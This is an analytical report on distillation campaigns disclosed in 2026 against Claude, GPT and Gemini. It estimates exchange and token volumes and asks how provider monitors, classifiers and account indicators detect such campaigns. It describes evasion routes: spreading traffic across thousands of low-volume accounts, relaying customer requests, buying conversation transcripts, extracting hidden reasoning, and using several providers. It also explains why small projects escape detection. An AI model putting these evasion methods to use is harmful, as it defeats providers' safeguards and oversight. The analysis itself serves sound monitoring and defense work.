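The accusations began on February 12, when OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts the same month. Anthropic published the first large figures on February 23 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

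In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, as described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on September 30. The table takes OpenAI's request count from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* and the size of a related group of users from Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*

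| Disclosure | Accused | Volume | Accounts | Period | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | – | over 100,000 prompts | – | – | Gemini |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | about 24,000 for all three companies | before February 23 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | | | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
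| | MiniMax | over 13 million | | | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Anthropic's letter, June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | April 22 to June 5 | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | May to July | Reasoning traces, agents, software engineering |
| | Moonshot | over 23 million | – | May to July | Reasoning traces |
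| | Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | ten days | Answers for its own customers, partly saved for training |
| | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | – | 14 days in July | Reasoning traces |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning traces, data cleaning |
| | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions |
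| OpenAI, September | Operators partly linked to Moonshot | 16,000 requests | over 4,000 users | July 24 and 25 | Hidden reasoning |
| | Related group, similar prompts | – | over 15,000 users | July | Hidden reasoning |

The five company totals in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges. The 300,000 relayed requests are probably part of Moonshot's 23 million, so this sum does not include them separately.

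The two counts for Alibaba can't be added either, because they overlap in May and early June. The earlier count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If it included every exchange Alibaba sent up to June 5, at least 122 million of the later 151 million came after that date, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic got better at recognizing it. The September report gives a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

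### What the accused companies used the exchanges for

These counts include exchanges that may not have been used for training. Moonshot relayed requests to Claude from customers who believed they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. It showed them Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The volume of relayed traffic depends on how many customers Moonshot has, so it is a poor measure of how much training data Moonshot wanted. Relaying may have been a small part of Moonshot's total traffic to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about 30,000 a day, while its total for May to July averages 250,000 a day.

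DeepSeek also relayed some of its users' requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges in July were relayed.

Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges with Claude in ten days in June, most of them to clean up output it had already distilled. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one step that cleaned reasoning traces. It says Zhipu also used Claude to judge model outputs, filter training data and write tasks. If each training example passes through several such steps, the number of examples is a fraction of the number of exchanges, even if none are discarded.

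Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude and saved the results for SFT and RL. It also had Claude judge answers and reconstruct the software environments where the sessions took place. Alibaba used Claude to help build its RL environments and internal development tools.

For agent work, the number of exchanges also has to be divided by the number each attempt at a task takes. At the 40 exchanges per attempt assumed in the coding section, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 3.8 million attempts. OpenThoughts-Agent collected about a million attempts, including those from its search for good tasks.

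MiniMax's campaign provides rare evidence of how a developer chooses a teacher. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A stronger model isn't always a better teacher, and MiniMax can't have done much testing in a day. It presumably assumed that the newer Claude would be a better teacher, or switched part of its traffic to find out.

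### Lambert's estimate and what it counts

The providers did not report token counts. Lambert, writing in Interconnects after the February disclosure, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax come to 164 to 410 billion tokens, which he rounds to 150 to 400 billion. He considers that enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, he cites the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's SFT set and says a set ten times that size would be very reasonable.

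The same assumption gives 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. Lambert thought that so few samples would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing.

Lambert's range is about right for long reasoning answers, such as the traces in OpenThoughts3. But most of the traffic in his estimate came from MiniMax, which targeted agentic coding, where exchanges tend to be mostly input. In the coding section's worked example, the average step sends the model 17,600 tokens and gets 300 back. His range is therefore a good guess at the total input and output tokens per exchange, but it is probably much too high for the tokens Claude wrote in this kind of work.

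The table below compares his assumption with a lower one of 1,300 tokens per exchange, which corresponds to one agent step with 300 tokens of text and commands and 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Tokens at 1,300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Moonshot, to February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 4.4 billion |
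| MiniMax, to February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 17 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 196 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion | 30 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion | 16 billion |

The lower column fits DeepSeek's early exchanges worst, because those were mainly reasoning and grading tasks. For the companies that collected reasoning traces in the summer, the true figure could be anywhere between the two columns.

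The choice affects Lambert's comparison with Olmo 3, because an SFT set doesn't include the history that an agent resends at every step. MiniMax's exchanges would cover about 325,000 attempts, including failures, which come to about 11 billion tokens without the repeated history. By that count, MiniMax collected about half as much text as Olmo 3's set contains, rather than ten times as much.

Even the low estimates are large compared with the published cases. MiniMax's 17 billion tokens are twice the 8.4 billion estimated for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Training a 32-billion-parameter student once on Alibaba's 196 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty but below the treaty's threshold for prohibiting post-training. A company would rarely train on everything it collected, and it could easily stay under both thresholds by training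 on a smaller selection.

DeepSeek's early campaign involved 150,000 exchanges, which is small compared with what a frontier developer needs. But it is more than twice the number of requests that s1 sent to Gemini, and about four times the estimate for the larger medical set. A state that wanted to distill a single skill could do a great deal with that many exchanges.

Lambert's view of DeepSeek as a minor user of Claude also looks outdated, at least in terms of volume. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek sent 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the entire earlier campaign.

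### "Billions" and "trillions" of tokens

Two other token figures are in circulation, and neither measures what Lambert was estimating.

In April, the White House's science office wrote in a memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026) that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale extraction campaigns. In September, a public advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

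The agencies' figure of billions of tokens over millions of exchanges is too loose to support a calculation. Taken literally, it comes to something like a thousand tokens per exchange, close to the low assumption in the table. But it could mean 3 billion tokens or 900 billion, and the agencies don't say whether they count only the models' output or the prompts as well. They give a figure for only one company, and it is hardly more precise. They say Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

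The advisory also contains details that are hard to reconcile with the public record. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all of which came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain some of these entries, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after the stated period ended.

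The advisory's list of teachers for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so using it would not require unauthorized access and might not show up in a provider's records. The agencies presumably have intelligence that they can't publish, but these entries are a reason not to treat the advisory as an independent check on the companies' counts.

The second figure comes from Anthropic, which said in October that it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Claude never answered this traffic, so the figure measures what the networks tried to send and adds nothing to what anyone extracted. Most of it was probably input. In the worked example, a trillion tokens of agent traffic corresponds to about 56 million exchanges, for which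 the model would have written only about 17 billion tokens of text and commands. Some of the refused requests must also have come from resellers' ordinary customers, who had no interest in training a model.

The three figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Lambert guessed the number of tokens in exchanges that two companies completed with one provider. The agencies described six companies and at least four model families over nearly two years, and Anthropic reported what it refused to process. Estimating teacher volume requires the number of tokens that the teacher generated for the student's developer, which no provider has published.

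### What the counts leave out

A provider can count only the exchanges it detects and can attribute. Anthropic's totals rose from 16 million exchanges in February to 190 million in September, but the February disclosure doesn't include the campaigns' start dates, so one can't compare the rates. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also miss teacher text that a developer gets from someone else. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations would appear in Anthropic's records under the accounts of the people who had them, so Anthropic gives no exchange count for SenseTime.

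All the named operators are companies. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but do not say it ran them. A state project to distill only a narrow skill could be far smaller than any of these campaigns, and nobody knows whether providers would have noticed it.

The providers also have an interest in how the public interprets these numbers. In February, Anthropic argued that the campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls" on advanced chips, a policy it had long supported. In its June letter, the company asked Congress to make it easier for American companies to share information about threats, to close loopholes in the chip rules and to penalize Chinese companies that distill. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai, replying to the accusations, points out the connection with export controls.

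This gives Anthropic a motive to present the campaigns as large, but it doesn't make the counts wrong. The company has the request logs, and inventing millions of exchanges in a letter to the Senate would be risky. The more realistic concern is how it decides which exchanges belong to a campaign. Relayed customer requests, data cleaning and help with programming all enlarge the totals, and a stricter definition of distillation would exclude some of them.

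Outsiders can't easily check the attributions. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other companies confirmed some of the identifications. It published only a summary of this evidence. OpenAI was more tentative. It linked the core of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

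### The replies from China

In July, Moonshot denied that it had produced its Kimi K3 model through distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

The dates partly support Moonshot on this point. It released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted came on July 24 and 25, so they can't have contributed to the model as released. OpenAI also saw low-volume activity earlier in July, but that began about two weeks before the release, which left little time to train on the results.

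The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, though Lambert doubts that Fable 5 came out early enough to matter much. Anthropic's September report says that the Moonshot requests it examined went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. These doubts apply only to Fable 5, not to Claude in general. Anthropic attributes 26 million exchanges to Moonshot over the two disclosures.

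DeepSeek denied in 2025 that R1's success depended on its rivals' output. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and a sign of anxiety about losing technological hegemony. He added that the whole industry uses distillation to compress models. These remarks concern American motives and the legitimacy of the technique, not whether the exchanges took place. Tian isn't a neutral observer, as Anthropic named his former employer less than three months later.

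### The unpublished gain per exchange

Using a campaign's volume to estimate what a state would need requires knowing how much the student improved for a given number of exchanges. Neither the accused companies nor the providers have published this. The companies don't acknowledge the data, and the providers can't see the training.

Anthropic comes closest to estimating the necessary volume in its September report. The company says its own research found that distillation can deliver significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no number. The claim is easy to believe, because the published projects got large gains in all three areas with between a thousand and about 2 million requests. But it would be true whether the necessary volume were a tenth of Alibaba's or a ten-thousandth.

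Anthropic also reports that a student trained on a frontier model's output can become more capable in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If this is true, a provider can't infer the purpose of a campaign from the topics of its requests. Anthropic gives no figures for this claim either, so readers can't tell whether the effect is large enough to matter.

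The outcome is known for one campaign, which Zhipu ran before releasing GLM-5.3 to distill cyber skills from another American company's best model, with Claude Opus 4.6 grading the answers. The Tribune reports that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This suggests that the campaign helped, but it is unclear how much, because Zhipu built the challenges itself from public data on software vulnerabilities, and there is no version of GLM-5.3 trained without the American model's answers to compare it with. Anthropic gives no count for this operation either.

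### The reductions that providers claim

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the same claim as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens distillers extract. Anthropic credits tighter control over where reasoning data can go, a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and restrictions on repeat offenders, including bans on tens of thousands of accounts. It says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent.

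Bans alone had worked less well. When Anthropic shut down one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

The claimed reduction is in a quantity that Anthropic can only partly observe. If a distiller found a route the company doesn't know about, the measured total would fall because the distiller's tokens would no longer be counted. The estimate also seems rough, since its range spans a factor of ten. The figure covers reasoning tokens, not the visible answers and commands that customers still receive.

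How much the reduction hampers a project depends on the project's size. If it applied evenly, a campaign like Alibaba's would still have collected 2 to 20 billion tokens in three months by the low estimate, and the middle of that range is enough for a set as large as DeepSeek's. A campaign the size of MiniMax's would have collected 0.17 to 1.7 billion tokens, which would be a serious loss for a company building a general model. But s1.1 needed only about 10 million tokens, so even at the bottom of that range a state could collect enough for a small, well-chosen set many times over.

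OpenAI doesn't make a comparable claim about volume for its July case. It describes the activity it found as an attempt at extraction that was "not necessarily successful". It says it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28 and has since strengthened its protections. Some outside evidence suggests that the providers' fixes work. Tom's Hardware describes a study by independent researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks.

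## The estimates set beside ordinary provider traffic

The published projects are a better guide to how much teacher output a state would need than the companies accused in 2026, which may have collected far more than they needed. By the projects' figures, distilling one skill takes between about a thousand and ten million requests. Even ten million is a fifteenth of what Anthropic counted for Alibaba.

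### Low, middle and high estimates

The low estimate for each skill comes from a small dataset that produced a large gain. The middle estimate follows a single project as its developers ran it. The high estimate combines the largest published dataset with the yield from a project that discarded answers failing a check. An (e) marks an extrapolated figure, either borrowed from another case or calculated from an assumed yield or response length. Teacher tokens include only the tokens the teacher model writes, not the prompts.

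| Skill | Estimate | Kept set | Yield | Requests | Teacher tokens | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math reasoning | Low | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 10 million (e) | s1.1 |
| | Middle | 1,000 | 1.7% | 59,000 | 212 million | s1 |
| | High | 850,000 | 50% (e) | 1.7 million (e) | 20 billion (e) | OpenThoughts3's math examples, at DeepSeek's probable yield |
| Contest coding | Low | 100,000 | 100% (e) | 100,000 (e) | 0.7 billion (e) | OlympicCoder |
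| | Middle | 211,000 | 50% (e) | 420,000 (e) | 3.1 billion (e) | DeepSeek's code examples |
| | High | 1.1 million | 34% (e) | 3.2 million (e) | 24 billion (e) | OpenCodeReasoning, Python and C++ |
| Software agents | Low | 500 | 28% (e) | 52,000 (e) | 16 million (e) | SWE-smith's smaller set |
| | Middle | 5,016 | 28% | 520,000 (e) | 160 million (e) | SWE-smith |
| | High | 100,000 | 28% (e) | 10 million (e) | 3.1 billion (e) | OpenThoughts-Agent, at SWE-smith's yield and attempt length |
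| New domain | Low | 1,000 | 62% (e) | 1,600 (e) | 2 million (e) | m1, medicine, 32B student |
| | Middle | 23,493 | 62% | 38,000 | 50 million (e) | m1, medicine, 7B student |
| | High | 360,000 | 12% | 3 million (e) | 4 billion (e) | Chemistry experiment of 2026 |

These estimates apply only to the levels of skill that the students reached, mostly on tests from 2024 and 2025.

For math, the estimate depends most on whether the developer already has good questions, as was the case for s1.1 but not s1. The high estimate is realistic mainly for a small student model, since a larger one needs far fewer examples.

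For contest coding, the estimate depends most on whether the developer discards wrong answers. Without that filter, the high estimate falls to 1.1 million requests and 8 billion tokens. Ahmad and colleagues trained a better student model when they kept the wrong answers, so a well-informed developer would probably be nearer the lower figure. The table's figures are based on answers as long as DeepSeek's code examples, and answers close to the 16,000-token cap would double the token total.

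The agent estimates depend on the number of exchanges behind each kept trajectory. At 29 exchanges per attempt, with 28 percent of attempts kept, each kept trajectory takes 104 exchanges, or about 10 million for 100,000 trajectories. By the estimate in the coding section, Raoof and colleagues' own 100,000 trajectories took about 1.6 million. The token estimates depend more on hidden reasoning. A thousand hidden tokens per exchange would raise the high estimate from 3.1 billion to 13.5 billion tokens.

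In a new domain, the main unknown is how much the base model already knows about the field, which a provider can't observe.

A monitor would have to track both requests and output, because the high agent estimate has three times as many requests as the high coding estimate but an eighth as much output. The agent project would also send about 137 billion input tokens, by the formula in the coding section.

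### A large project in a provider's totals

Suppose a state makes 2 million requests over 90 days, and the teacher generates 20 billion tokens in reply, slightly more than the high estimate for math. That averages about 22,000 requests a day and 154,000 tokens a minute.

At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI said its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. Google said that month that it processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported for the third quarter of 2025 that customers were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through direct API use of its models. It also said that nearly 150 cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months.

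| Comparison | Tokens per minute | The project's size relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 billion | 0.0026% |
| Google's models, direct API use | 7 billion | 0.0022% |
| Google, all products | 30 billion | 0.0005% |
| One customer with a trillion tokens a year | 1.9 million | 8% |

The project's 20 billion tokens are about one part in 39,000 of OpenAI's API traffic. At a provider with a hundredth of that traffic, they would still be only a quarter of one percent. These traffic totals are a year old, so the project's share of current traffic is probably smaller. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, based a 2025 study on more than 100 trillion tokens of its own traffic, and the project would be 0.02 percent of that.

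User numbers give a separate check. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports Sam Altman's figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. If each sends only one request a week, OpenAI receives 171 million a day, and the project's 22,000 daily requests are about one in 7,700. Most people presumably send more than one, which would make the project's share smaller.

The project would be just as hard to see in a provider's revenue. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, 20 billion tokens cost $200,000, or about $800,000 at an annual rate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's API business added over $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in one month (*OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*). The project would account for less than a thousandth of that growth.

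The project's share of output could be considerably higher than the table shows, because the providers' totals probably include customers' prompts, while the project's 20 billion tokens are all output. If only a tenth of OpenAI's API tokens were output, the project's share of that output would be 0.026 percent, which is ten times the figure in the table but still far too small to notice in a total that changes from day to day.

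Even the largest known campaign would be a small fraction of traffic on the scale of OpenAI's API. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had been as long as the average agent step in the coding section's example, they would have totaled about 2.7 trillion tokens in three months. That is about 20 million tokens a minute, or a third of one percent of OpenAI's API traffic in 2025. Alibaba collected the exchanges from Anthropic, and their share of Anthropic's traffic would be different.

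Volume is more useful for comparing individual customers. The project would use tokens at a rate of 81 billion a year, about a twelfth of what a trillion-token customer uses. If the number of customers above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, as is roughly true of companies in general, Google would have around 1,800 customers at least as large as the project. This is a guess from a single data point, but it suggests that a monitor could rank customers by volume and get a list short enough to review by hand. The project would be on that list only if all its traffic ran through one account at one provider. Projects at the low and middle estimates for math and medicine would be too small to appear on it even then.

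### What gave the smallest campaigns away

Providers have nevertheless caught campaigns smaller than most of the estimates. In the smallest, on July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests. Ten of the twelve estimates are larger. Six are larger than the 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's early campaign, the smallest that Anthropic reported.

The next table shows each campaign's average number of exchanges per account per day. The Zhipu figure is based on the assumption that the 273 accounts and the 3 million exchanges belong to the same ten-day operation.

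| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators partly linked to Moonshot | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | about 2 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu | over 3 million | 273 | 10 | about 1,100 |

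Some accounts were busier than average, but in the first four campaigns the typical account was no busier than that of an ordinary person who uses a chatbot for work. A per-account volume limit could have flagged Zhipu's accounts but probably few of the others. The three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February also averaged under 700 exchanges per account over their whole duration, based on the totals repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

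In OpenAI's case, the strongest signal was the content of the requests. They were attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which few ordinary users make, and OpenAI found a related group of users by the similarity of their prompts. The number of requests can't have contributed much, since 8,000 a day is small for a company that serves over a billion people. The tentative attribution to Moonshot came afterward.

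DeepSeek's early campaign stood out for its coordination, with what Anthropic describes as synchronized traffic across accounts. Anthropic says the prompts in all three February campaigns differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. It attributed the campaigns using technical records such as request metadata, which in one case led to specific researchers at the company behind the campaign, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*.

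Attribution may also have made the small counts possible. Once a provider has linked a few accounts to a company, it can search its logs for everything those accounts sent, including activity too small to have triggered an alert. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would have noticed a campaign of that size from an unknown actor.

The Xiaomi and Moonshot cases support the same conclusion. Most of the requests these companies passed on from their own users would have looked ordinary, because ordinary people wrote them. Volume is also an unlikely explanation, at 6 or 13 exchanges per account per day. Links between the accounts are the best remaining explanation, though Xiaomi's requests to judge answers may have contributed.

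Researchers disagree about how much a provider can learn from the requests themselves. Jiang (2026) writes in *DistillGuard* that a provider can't distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic agrees that a single prompt can look harmless, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but says the pattern becomes clear when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Both claims can be true because Jiang is describing one request and Anthropic is describing a large set of them. The disagreement matters most for small distillation projects, which produce too few requests for a pattern to emerge.

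Some legitimate work produces similar patterns. A company that tests models may send the same few hundred math problems 16 times each, with long reasoning in every reply. Customers also use models to label data or to write training material for narrow tools, which many providers allow to some extent. A monitor who sees only the requests would struggle to tell these customers from a state building a training set. Knowing who the customer is and what it does with the answers would settle the question, but neither appears in the text of the requests.

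The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three indicators that use account behavior instead of content:

- **Usage relative to subscription.** Subscribers pay a flat fee, and most use much less than their plan allows. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, which would keep each account near its limit.
- **Maximum usage from a new account.** A business usually starts with tests and sends more requests as its product attracts users. A developer with a finished list of prompts has no reason to build up slowly.
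- **Enterprise-scale throughput.** This means a flow of requests as heavy as a large company's. It is more suspicious when the account holder has no known product that would need it.

In the worked example, 22,000 requests a day from a single new account would probably trigger the second and third indicators. The first doesn't apply to customers who pay by the token, since they have no flat fee to exceed. Programmers who run coding agents all day also stay near their plan's limit, and a company that switches providers can reach full volume on its first day. The low estimate for math would trigger none of the indicators, since a thousand requests with long answers could be one programmer's work in a week.

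Banning accounts quickly doesn't solve this problem either. Anthropic has banned some groups of accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. The article says Anthropic connects repetition, similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests across accounts. A ban within two hours is fast enough to stop a large project early. But at the worked example's rate, a developer would send about 1,850 requests in that time, more than the thousand or so that s1.1 used.

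Several of these signals disappear when a project uses more than one provider, so the agencies also ask model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. This comparison may be more useful to a treaty monitor than a better filter at any one company. Purchased logs of other people's conversations never appear as the buyer's traffic, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the practice is hard to stop because the original users were legitimate.

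### False alarms at a rate of 0.1 percent

A detector is useful only if most of its alarms are worth investigating. Anthropic gives a false positive rate of less than 0.1 percent for its new defenses. The Straits Times applies that figure to the whole safety system, while the Tribune applies it to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. KultureGeek also attributes it to filters that examine requests.

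The figure most likely means that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. It doesn't measure the rate of mistaken account bans or the share of customers Anthropic wrongly suspects of distillation. The classifier is also designed to detect only attempts to obtain protected reasoning, so it could work as intended and still not flag a customer who collects a million ordinary answers.

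Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage defense against other harmful requests. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flagged exchange goes to the second classifier instead of being refused. If the first stage flagged 5 percent of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirmed 2 percent of those, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent.

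How many alarms are real depends on how rare distillation is:

real share = (N_d × d) / (N_d × d + N_h × f)

N_d is the number of items that belong to the project and d is the share of them the detector catches. N_h is the number of harmless items and f is the false positive rate. An item can be a request, a user or a business, and the choice changes the result.

The next table applies a rate of 0.1 percent to a service with as many users as ChatGPT. It assumes that the detector recognizes any kind of distillation and catches every item in the project, which is much better than a real system could do. The project sends 22,000 requests a day from either 1,000 user accounts or a single business account. The table also assumes that the service has a million business customers.

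| What the detector judges | Harmless items | False alarms | Real alarms | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in one day | 171 million | 171,000 | 22,000 | 11% |
| Users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 0.08% |
| Business customers | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The first row is the most favorable and the least realistic. If users sent ten requests a week instead of one, the real share would fall to about 1 percent. For the smallest math project, with a thousand requests on a single day, the share would be 0.6 percent even at one request per user.

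An inspector couldn't investigate 1.2 million people for each thousand real accounts, but could manage a list of a thousand businesses, especially if someone can ask each business what it uses the model for. A treaty body would therefore do better to apply this kind of detector to business customers above a certain size than to all users, though it would then miss projects that run through personal accounts.

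Providers can improve these odds by counting repeated alarms. If each user sends 100 harmless requests a month, and each request has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, nearly a tenth of users would set off at least one alarm a month. At ChatGPT's scale, that is 114 million people, but fewer than a hundred people would set off five or more. A project whose requests trigger the detector half the time would set off five alarms within its first few dozen requests.

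This calculation assumes false alarms are independent, and they usually aren't. A researcher who studies how models reason, or a company that tests them, would send similar requests every day and trigger the detector repeatedly. Most of the repeatedly flagged accounts could belong to customers like these. The method filters out random errors but not legitimate customers whose work resembles distillation.

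Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, including legitimate ones that its filters reject by mistake, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. A business that sends 22,000 requests a day could have as many as 22 a day wrongly blocked, which is a nuisance but hardly a serious burden. Losing its account would be much worse, and the 0.1 percent rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

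### How output-side defenses change the volume

A provider can make each response less useful as training data instead of looking for distillation. The agencies recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers. If this works, a project needs more requests to get the same result, which would also make the project easier to detect.

Jiang tested nine such defenses by collecting answers to 10,000 prompts from Qwen3-14B and training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on altered versions of them. The defenses paraphrased the answers, replaced some with deliberately wrong ones, or withheld part of the text. The table shows the strongest version of each. HumanEval+ tests a model's ability to write short Python programs, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a model rates from 1 to 10. The last column gives the relative loss in the teacher's own MATH-500 score when its answers pass through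 the same defense.

| Defense | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher's loss in math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| 30 percent wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |

Removing the teacher's working, so that the student saw only final answers, was the only change that had a large effect, and only on math. It also made the teacher much less useful to everyone else, as its math score fell from 78.4 to 12.6. Jiang suggests that code is resistant because a program already contains the reasoning behind it.

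The experiment is weaker evidence against the other defenses than it appears. Guha and colleagues measured the same student at 70.8 on MATH-500 before any training, which is higher than the 67.8 it scored here after training on unaltered answers. The two teams may have run the test differently, but distillation seems to have added little or nothing to the student's math score. If so, the experiment can't show whether paraphrasing removes a gain. The teacher also ran without its reasoning mode, so the results don't show how the defenses affect the long reasoning traces that transferred math skill in other projects.

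Jiang used 10,000 examples throughout, so the effect on volume has to come from calculation. If a provider replaces a share r of its answers with wrong ones, and the developer can check answers and discards those that fail, then

requests = K / (y × (1 − r))

Replacing 30 percent of the answers multiplies the number of requests needed by 1.43, and replacing 5 percent multiplies it by 1.05. Both increases are much smaller than the differences between the low, middle and high estimates. Student models in several published projects also learned well from sets with many wrong answers, so some developers might not need extra requests. Deliberately wrong answers could do more harm than ordinary mistakes on hard problems, but Jiang's math and coding scores show little sign of this.

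The agencies' version of this defense would alter only the responses to suspected distillers, which protects most customers. But a false alarm would do more harm than if the provider had blocked the request, because the customer may rely on a subtly wrong answer without knowing that anything went wrong.

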